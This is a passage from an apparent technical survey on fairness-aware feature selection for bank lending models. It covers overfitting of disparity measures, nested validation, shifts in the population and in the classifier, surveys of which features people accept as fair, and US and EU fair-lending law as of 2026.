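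*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses these intervals to count only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't plausibly explain. A wrapper that scored subsets this way would respond less to noise, but it would also ignore a large gap in a group too small to test. A cautious bank could instead require the upper end of the interval to be below its limit. With 50 people per group and approval rates near 0.5, no subset could meet a limit of 0.15, since the interval around even a measured gap of zero extends to 0.20. To get a margin of ±0.05, the bank would need about 770 people in each group.

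### Overfitting in practice

Researchers knew that wrappers could overfit before anyone built fair ones. Loughrey and Cunningham (2005), in *Overfitting in Wrapper-Based Feature Subset Selection*, warn that the more subsets a wrapper visits, the more likely it is to pick one that does badly on new data, and they suggest stopping genetic searches early. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) links overfitting to the variance of the score that guides the selection. Adding disparity to the score makes overfitting worse because disparity is a noisier measure than accuracy. With 50 people per group, an accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the gap in approval rates between groups.

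The experiments of Neutatz and colleagues fit this account. For searches that failed to meet the required limits, they report the average distance from those limits on validation and test data. Without feature selection, the distance was 0.43 on validation data and 0.44 on test data. Between validation and test data, it rose from 0.20 to 0.24 for a ranking by association with the label, from 0.15 to 0.20 for forward selection, and from 0.19 to 0.26 for NSGA-II. The increase was larger for the more flexible searches, but the distances vary widely between scenarios and cover accuracy and other constraints as well as fairness.

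Studies of other fair learning methods show the same effect when data are scarce. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) searched over model settings and found large differences between validation and test fairness on COMPAS, mainly because the dataset is small. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) also used COMPAS and found that several training methods were less fair on test data than on training data, especially with few training records. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), which used the Adult dataset, one method met a constraint for Black people much better than an unconstrained model did on the training and validation data, but no better on the test data. The validation set contained only 42 Black high earners.

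Measuring fairness on held-out records doesn't always make the gains hold on new data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) found that enforcing constraints on a separate validation set helped them hold on new data. But in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), imposing a fairness penalty on a holdout set made test fairness worse in every case. One likely reason is that the neural networks had a huge number of weights they could adjust to fit the holdout set. A wrapper can only switch features on or off, so it has much less freedom, but it still fits its choice to the validation folds.

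A project plan from the Data Science Institute (2022) warns that, among many models that perform well, the one with the least disparity in the sample may discriminate more on new data. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) say developers might also create this problem on purpose.

### Nested validation and the final test

Nested validation estimates how well the whole search works on people it has not seen. With five outer folds, the bank proceeds as follows:

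1. It sets one outer fold aside.
2. It runs the complete search on the other four, using inner folds to score the subsets.
3. It trains a classifier on the winning subset and measures accuracy and disparity on the outer fold.
4. It repeats this for each outer fold and combines the results.

For forward selection on 14 features, this means training up to 2,625 classifiers instead of 525. The five searches may select five different subsets, so the result describes the search procedure and not any particular subset. To evaluate the subset it will use, the bank still needs a test set kept out of every search.

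*Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods* (Reunanen, 2003) shows that the scores guiding a search are not a reliable way to compare two selection methods, because a more intensive search overfits them more. A genetic algorithm may therefore beat forward selection on validation scores but lose on independent data.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) explains that a solution on the Pareto front in the validation data may not be on it in the test data. The bank should therefore choose one subset from the front before it uses the test set.

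The final test has sampling error too, so the bank should report an interval along with the gap. It should also choose the groups, the fairness measure and the approval threshold before the test, because changing only the evaluation method can greatly change a model's fairness score (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024).

### Unstable selections

In the bank's three-feature example with w = 0.5, history and income (HI) score 0.73, and the full set (HIP), which adds postcode, scores 0.70. If the difference between the two measured scores has a standard error of 0.03, a search comparing only these two sets would choose HIP in about 16% of random splits, and the bank would then use postcode because of sampling error.

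Instability can occur without overfitting. For example, if two features are identical, the search may pick either one without changing the model's predictions. A genetic algorithm can also overfit while selecting the same subset every time, if that subset scores well by chance on one set of folds. Changing the random seed will not reveal this, so the bank should repeat the search on different splits or resampled records as well as with different seeds.

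If the search drops postcode in 18 of 20 such runs, the bank has fairly good evidence that dropping it improves the score. If it drops postcode in 11 of 20, the choice is close to random. The runs share most of their records, though, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

### When the population changes

A feature subset that meets a fairness criterion today can fail it next year if the population changes, even if fairness was measured without error. Suppose income and length of repayment history have the same spread in both groups and are independent within each group. Group a averages half a standard deviation more income, and group b averages half a standard deviation more history. A bank's model that adds the two features with equal weights approves 50% of each group. The bank then expands to a region where the groups have equally long histories. Group b no longer has longer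 histories to offset its lower income, so the same model approves about 57% of group a and 43% of group b.

The bank cannot detect this with a test set drawn from the old region. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) say in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that fair models rarely carry over to new contexts, but that an automated search for them carries over much better. This suggests that the bank should rerun its wrapper on data from the new region and keep measuring the gap after deployment. It can measure approval gaps as soon as it makes decisions, but it has to wait to see who repays before it can measure true positive rates.

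### A causal test of fairness practices

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, a January 2026 paper by Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, tests whether common practices still work on slightly different datasets. They used Adult, COMPAS, a bank-marketing dataset, and data on law students, school students and heart disease. They tested three standard selection methods and the removal of the protected attribute:

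- SelectKBest keeps the k features most strongly associated with the label, in this case at least half of them.
- SelectFpr keeps every feature whose association with the label is significant at the 5% level.
- SelectPercentile keeps the top 10% of features, which is only one or two on these datasets.

Monjezi and colleagues created the new datasets by first inferring causal graphs from the original data. It is often unclear from the data which way an arrow points. In Adult, for example, gender may influence occupation or the reverse. The researchers generated artificial records from the different versions of each graph, rejected unrealistic ones, and searched for two datasets on which the same practice had very different effects.

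In one example, features were dropped from Adult at random. With an arrow from gender to occupation, dropping some features raised the gap in true positive rates by up to 0.15, and dropping others lowered it by up to 0.13. With the arrow reversed, dropping features always lowered the gap.

They also simulated a label shift, in which the share of favourable labels changes. They cite census data in which the share of people earning above $50,000 rose from 30% in 2015 to 39% in 2016. To imitate this, they added a random amount to the probability of a favourable label. The table shows how each practice changed the gap in true positive rates for logistic regression on the two most different datasets they found. The change in accuracy is in brackets.

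| Dataset, attribute | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile | Attribute dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | +0.06 (0), −0.27 (−0.02) | +0.02 (0), −0.01 (0) | +0.40 (−0.06), −0.33 (−0.13) | +0.24 (−0.24), −0.26 (−0.02) |
| COMPAS, race | +0.08 (0), −0.01 (0) | +0.08 (0), −0.01 (0) | +0.06 (−0.02), −0.04 (−0.02) | +0.09 (+0.05), −0.02 (0) |
| Bank marketing, age | +0.04 (−0.04), −0.12 (−0.02) | +0.01 (0), −0.01 (0) | +0.41 (−0.01), −0.28 (−0.08) | +0.12 (+0.12), −0.06 (−0.01) |
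| Law students, sex | +0.04 (−0.01), +0.01 (0) | 0 (0), 0 (0) | +0.02 (0), −0.02 (−0.01) | +0.03 (+0.01), +0.01 (0) |
| School students, sex | +0.01 (0), −0.01 (−0.01) | +0.01 (0), −0.01 (−0.01) | +0.01 (−0.01), −0.01 (−0.02) | +0.01 (0), −0.01 (0) |
| Heart disease, sex | +0.16 (0), −0.06 (−0.05) | +0.12 (0), −0.01 (−0.03) | +0.26 (−0.07), +0.01 (−0.10) | +0.16 (−0.15), −0.02 (0) |

Most practices could widen or narrow the gap on the same dataset. None of the three selection methods raised accuracy, and SelectPercentile lowered it by up to 13 points. The accuracy figures for dropping the attribute may contain an error, because in the corresponding results without a shift, one of the two accuracy changes equals the change in the gap on all six datasets.

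SelectFpr had the smallest effects, perhaps because it removes so few features. With thousands of records, even a weak association is statistically significant, so the filter keeps the feature. *Fair Preprocessing* had also found that SelectFpr caused little or no unfairness.

Monjezi and colleagues conclude that the practices lack robustness under a label shift, but the shift may not be the cause. Results ranged more widely without the shift in 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset and practice, and less widely in only four. SelectPercentile even raised the gap by 0.96 on the bank-marketing data.

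These are worst cases, and searching for them can also turn up chance results, especially on heart disease, which has only 297 records. On the original datasets, the three selection methods changed the gap by between −0.02 and +0.05. The experiments show that large changes in either direction are possible, but not how often a bank should expect them. Other mitigations had similar problems. For example, group-specific thresholds were robust in only 5 of 15 cases.

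The three selection methods are filters that ignore the protected attribute, so the results don't directly show how a wrapper would behave. If the bank reran a wrapper on each new dataset, it would measure the gap each time and could reject a subset that widened it. Without this check, the wrapper's old subset might do worse than a filter's, because the wrapper may have chosen features whose disparities cancelled only in the old data. Researchers could test this with the same software by selecting a subset on one generated dataset and measuring its disparity on the others.

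### Changing the classifier

A subset can also lose its fairness when the population stays the same but the bank changes its model. In the old region of the income and history example, a model that adds the two features together approves both groups at the same rate. A decision tree that splits only on income, at the overall average, would approve 60% of group a and 40% of group b.

Feature subsets often stay fair when the classifier changes. Neutatz and colleagues found this when they reused subsets selected for logistic regression with other models, and the subsets still met the minimum F1 score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. Galhotra and colleagues found that subsets from their causal filters also stayed fair with random forests and AdaBoost, another method that combines many simple models. Accuracy can be less reliable, and FairCFS did poorly with nearest neighbours on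 the credit card data.

The size of a filter's effect also depends on the classifier. In Monjezi and colleagues' tests without a shift, SelectKBest changed the gap by −0.14 to +0.29 with logistic regression, but by only −0.03 to +0.06 with decision trees and support vector machines.

A bank that expects to change its model could test every feature subset with several classifiers and score the subset by the largest disparity among them. With three classifiers of similar speed, the search would take about three times as long.

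## Public judgement and the law on which features may be used

A feature can make a bank's decisions more equal and still be illegal or wrong to use. In *Selecting For Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of model on American mortgage records from 2021. When the models included race as an input, denial rates for Black applicants fell and the expected value of the loans rose. Yet US credit law forbids lenders to use race this way, and many people would object to it whatever the result. Their objection is about fair process, meaning how the bank reaches a decision. A wrapper that scores feature subsets on accuracy and disparity, such as a gap in approval rates, measures only outcomes.

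### Asking people which features are fair

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) surveyed people to measure process fairness in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They list four reasons, apart from its effect on groups, why someone might object to using a feature. People may have no control over it (age, for example), it may be impossible to assess reliably, it may invade privacy, or it may have no causal connection with the outcome. Training data rarely contain this information.

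For each of two datasets, 200 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged every feature. One was COMPAS, with nine features. The other covered people whom New York police stopped on the street in 2011. It had 30 features, and the task was to predict whether a person was carrying an illegal weapon. The survey asked three questions about each feature:

1. Is it fair to use this information?
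2. Is it fair if it makes the prediction more accurate?
3. Is it fair if it makes one group more likely than another to get a false high-risk prediction?

The researchers deliberately left "fair" undefined. On COMPAS, the workers rated prior offences and the current charge highest, the defendant's juvenile record lower, and age, sex and race lowest. Ratings for the police data followed a similar pattern, with suspicion of a violent crime near the top, "acting furtively" lower down, and sex and race near the bottom.

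The ranking was much the same for all three questions. Approval was higher when a feature improved accuracy and much lower when it increased disparity. Only the size of these changes is informative, because the researchers excluded the few workers (under 5%) whose answers changed in the opposite direction.

Men and women gave similar answers, as did people of different races, but very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did. The very liberal workers' approval also dropped more when a feature increased disparity. A bank's results would therefore depend on the political views of the people it surveyed. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask, and their questions were about criminal justice, not lending.

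### From single features to subsets

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues define the process fairness of a feature subset as the share of people who accept every feature in it. The approval rates of individual features are not enough to calculate this share. If 80% of people accept each of three features, the share who accept all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much the groups objecting to each feature overlap.

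Suppose the bank asks ten customers whether they object to the use of repayment history (H), income (I) or postcode (P). One customer objects to history. Two object to income, including the one who objects to history, and six object to postcode, including those two. The accuracies are the same as in the earlier example.

| Features | Process fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| I | 0.8 | 0.72 |
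| H, I | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| P | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| H, I, P | 0.4 | 0.81 |

If the bank wants at least half of its customers to accept the model, its best choice is HI.

This search is easier than a search for a small approval gap because objections have diminishing returns. Adding income loses two customers if the model has no other features, one if it already uses history, and none if it already uses postcode, since both objectors have already rejected the model. In general, let U(S) be the share of people who object to at least one feature in S. Then for any feature f outside T,

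U(S ∪ {f}) − U(S) ≥ U(T ∪ {f}) − U(T) whenever S is a subset of T.

A function with this property is called submodular. Accuracy often behaves similarly. In the bank's example, income adds 12 points of accuracy to a model with no features, 4 to a model that already uses history, and 1 to a model that already uses history and postcode.

When both quantities are submodular, a feature's contribution cannot grow as other features are added, so fast algorithms can find good subsets without trying them all. The approval gap lacks this property. In the same example, adding income to history raises the gap from 0.06 to 0.10, but adding it to history and postcode lowers the gap from 0.24 to 0.22.

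The theoretical guarantee is still weak. One of the algorithms is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible accuracy, but it may exceed the limit on objections by a bounded factor. If the best accuracy is 0.81, the guaranteed accuracy is only 0.51, which is worse than approving everyone. Even this guarantee does not strictly apply, because accuracy is only approximately submodular. Two features that predict repayment only in combination violate submodularity because they have increasing returns. This is a bigger problem for decision trees than for the logistic regression that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used.

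The algorithms did much better in practice. Their results were close to the best found by exhaustive search, both over all 512 subsets on COMPAS and over all 65,536 subsets of the 16 most informative police features. The researchers also ran the algorithms on all 30 police features, which have about 1.1 billion subsets. When they set a minimum accuracy and minimised objections, the result fell short of that minimum in 6 of 21 runs, by at most 0.006.

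Their second and third measures depend on whether a feature improves accuracy or increases disparity. They tested this by using each feature alone in a model. This gives each feature a fixed set of objectors, which keeps the measures submodular, but the test cannot detect a disparity that two features create only in combination.

### Accuracy, acceptance and gaps

On COMPAS, the researchers gradually raised the limit on the share of people who could object to the features used. When no objections were allowed, the best subset was empty. As the limit rose, adding the number of prior offences raised accuracy sharply, while adding the charge and the juvenile record helped little. At 55%, the search dropped the charge and juvenile features and combined prior offences with age. Accuracy jumped again, then hardly rose at higher limits. The most accurate models used a feature that about half of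 the workers considered unfair.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also measured disparity in outcomes by adding the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people to the gap in false negative rates. In both datasets, models using feature subsets that most people accepted had small gaps. The researchers attribute this to the accepted features revealing little about race. But widely accepted subsets also tend to be small, and a model with little information may make the same prediction for nearly everyone, which also keeps the gaps small.

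The researchers do not expect the pattern to hold in general, since an accepted feature can be correlated with race, as one of Galhotra and colleagues' admissible features on COMPAS was. A small disparity also does not make the process fair, because a wrapper like Belitz and colleagues' could keep a feature that most people reject as long as the measured disparity was small.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

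US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, including by deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, whatever the intention. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as a theory of employment discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

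The main US statute on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The value "husband" would be a problem for an American lender even if it revealed nothing about sex, because it indicates marital status.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules for the Act. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound credit scoring system may use age if it does not count old age against an applicant. It may not use any other protected characteristic. This rules out race as an input and very probably rules out separate approval thresholds for men and women.

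Disparate treatment depends on intent, so using a postcode is not unlawful merely because it reveals race. If the postcode also predicts repayment within each racial group, it is not purely a proxy by the Federal Reserve's definition, and the bank has an innocent explanation for using it. The choice is harder to defend if the postcode predicts repayment only by revealing race.

Disparate impact depends on the result and on the available alternatives. Before the 2026 rule, the commentary said that a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by means "less disparate in their impact". The bank's three features illustrate the test:

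- With history and postcode (accuracy 0.80, gap 0.24), the bank has a clearly better alternative. Adding income raises accuracy to 0.81 and lowers the gap to 0.22.
- With all three features, dropping postcode lowers the gap to 0.10 but also lowers accuracy to 0.78. The bank could argue that this model does not meet its business need as well.

The two theories can give a bank reasons both to delete a feature and to keep it. In the earlier example of the biased test, deleting postcode would protect the bank from an accusation of using a proxy for race. But it would also create a ten-point approval gap, which could support a claim of disparate impact.

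### How lenders review their variables

Lenders usually check for proxies using judgement and simple statistics. Sharma cites interviews by Black and colleagues in which practitioners described looking for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis" and keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables". The practitioners also complained that regulators had given them no concrete metrics. Lenders typically remove a variable once they identify it as a proxy.

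Sharma's test could produce such lists if a lender used two thresholds instead of one, though the lender would still have to choose the thresholds.

Lenders check for disparate impact separately. They calculate the adverse impact ratio (also called the disparate impact ratio) and may then search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity. To find one, they can retrain the model with adversarial debiasing, adjust its outputs, or drop or replace variables. A wrapper automates this last kind of search.

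Samad and colleagues recommend comparing different types of model early in development, which they call a horizontal search, whereas a vertical search tunes the settings of one type. A horizontal search requires only a few models, and models with similar accuracy can have quite different disparities. However, their data record whether lenders approved a mortgage, not whether the borrower repaid it, so a model can score well by reproducing past decisions. The work comes from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, with support from the bank Wells Fargo.

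Lenders and their critics also disagree about how much accuracy a bank should give up. Sharma notes an argument that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its business objective, however the lender defines it. Read strictly, this argument would let a lender reject HI for losing even one point of accuracy. A bank that sets a tolerance before the search, as in lexicographic selection, at least commits to it before knowing which model will benefit.

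### US federal policy in 2026

Federal agencies largely abandoned disparate impact in lending during 2026, after a 2025 executive order directed them to eliminate its use as far as possible. The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives 21 July as its effective date. Under the rule, ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Neutral criteria are a problem only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics.

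The CFPB bases this on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to effects, such as a ban on employment practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone. The CFPB finds no such wording in ECOA. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that the Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB replies that closely connected provisions justified that reading and that ECOA has none like them.

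The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, although the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed, without deciding, that the Act allows them.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The same month, seven agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to underserved groups (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). These programmes were an exception that let lenders consider group membership openly. Under the CFPB's rule, for-profit lenders can no longer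 use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

Lenders still have reasons to measure disparities. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages, so a bank could face such a claim for using postcode in its mortgage model but not, under the CFPB's reading, in its car-loan model. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* also lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules of their own.

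The courts may also reject the CFPB's reading. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations in Massachusetts sued to overturn parts of the rule. The National Consumer Law Center represents them, and its article *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case. This is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

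### Using group data to choose features

Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender evaluating creditworthiness may not consider information that it is allowed to hold only for self-testing. It is not obvious how this rule applies to a wrapper, which uses group data to choose a model's inputs but never to score an applicant.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate the demographic make-up of their applicants to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined to add this to the rule, saying that the necessary guidance would probably be too detailed for a regulation. It also said it had no authority to explain how to comply with other laws.

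The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to try to correct them. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the requirements do not specify how to do this or how much effort is enough. They cite the view that policymakers may expect developers to find and remove strong proxies.

As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the Act also lets these providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. That could make it hard for a bank to rerun a wrapper later, when its applicants have changed.

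### Is fairness-aware selection itself unequal treatment?

The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability can push lenders into discrimination that the law forbids. To avoid liability, a lender has to examine how its policies affect each racial group and may change them in response. The CFPB cites Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in a 2009 employment case that disparate-impact rules put "a racial thumb on the scales". It also worries that lenders who fear a policy's effect on one group may reject it even though it would expand access to credit. Some supporters of the CFPB's rule add that lenders end up balancing outcomes by race, a practice these supporters consider unconstitutional.

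Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact under several statutes and that the theory does not require any particular outcome. They say the CFPB gave no examples of lenders using protected characteristics to avoid liability. They also argue that credit differs from university admissions because applicants do not compete for a fixed number of places. This is true of a bank that lends to everyone above a certain score, but not of one that approves only the top 20% of applicants.

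A wrapper falls between the two positions. Its final model produces the same result for any two applicants with the same selected features, whatever their group. But the bank chose those features partly because of their effect on groups, and some people the full model would have approved will be refused a loan. Whether this is unequal treatment depends on whether the legal test is how the bank applies its rule to individuals or why it chose the rule.

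The bank's reason for keeping or dropping each feature may matter too. Dropping postcode because it may stand in for race seems relatively easy to defend. Suppose instead that the wrapper keeps a feature that barely predicts repayment, only because it raises approvals in group b and so offsets that group's lower incomes. Under the CFPB's new wording, a critic could say the bank uses this feature as a proxy to advantage group b. The bank could guard against this by requiring every selected feature to improve accuracy, but its search might then find fewer ways to narrow the gap.

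Selecting features by public acceptance largely avoids the dispute. The first of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' three questions requires no data on applicants' groups, so a bank could choose its features based on the answers without measuring any disparity. But it would have no assurance that a model using the accepted features treats groups alike.
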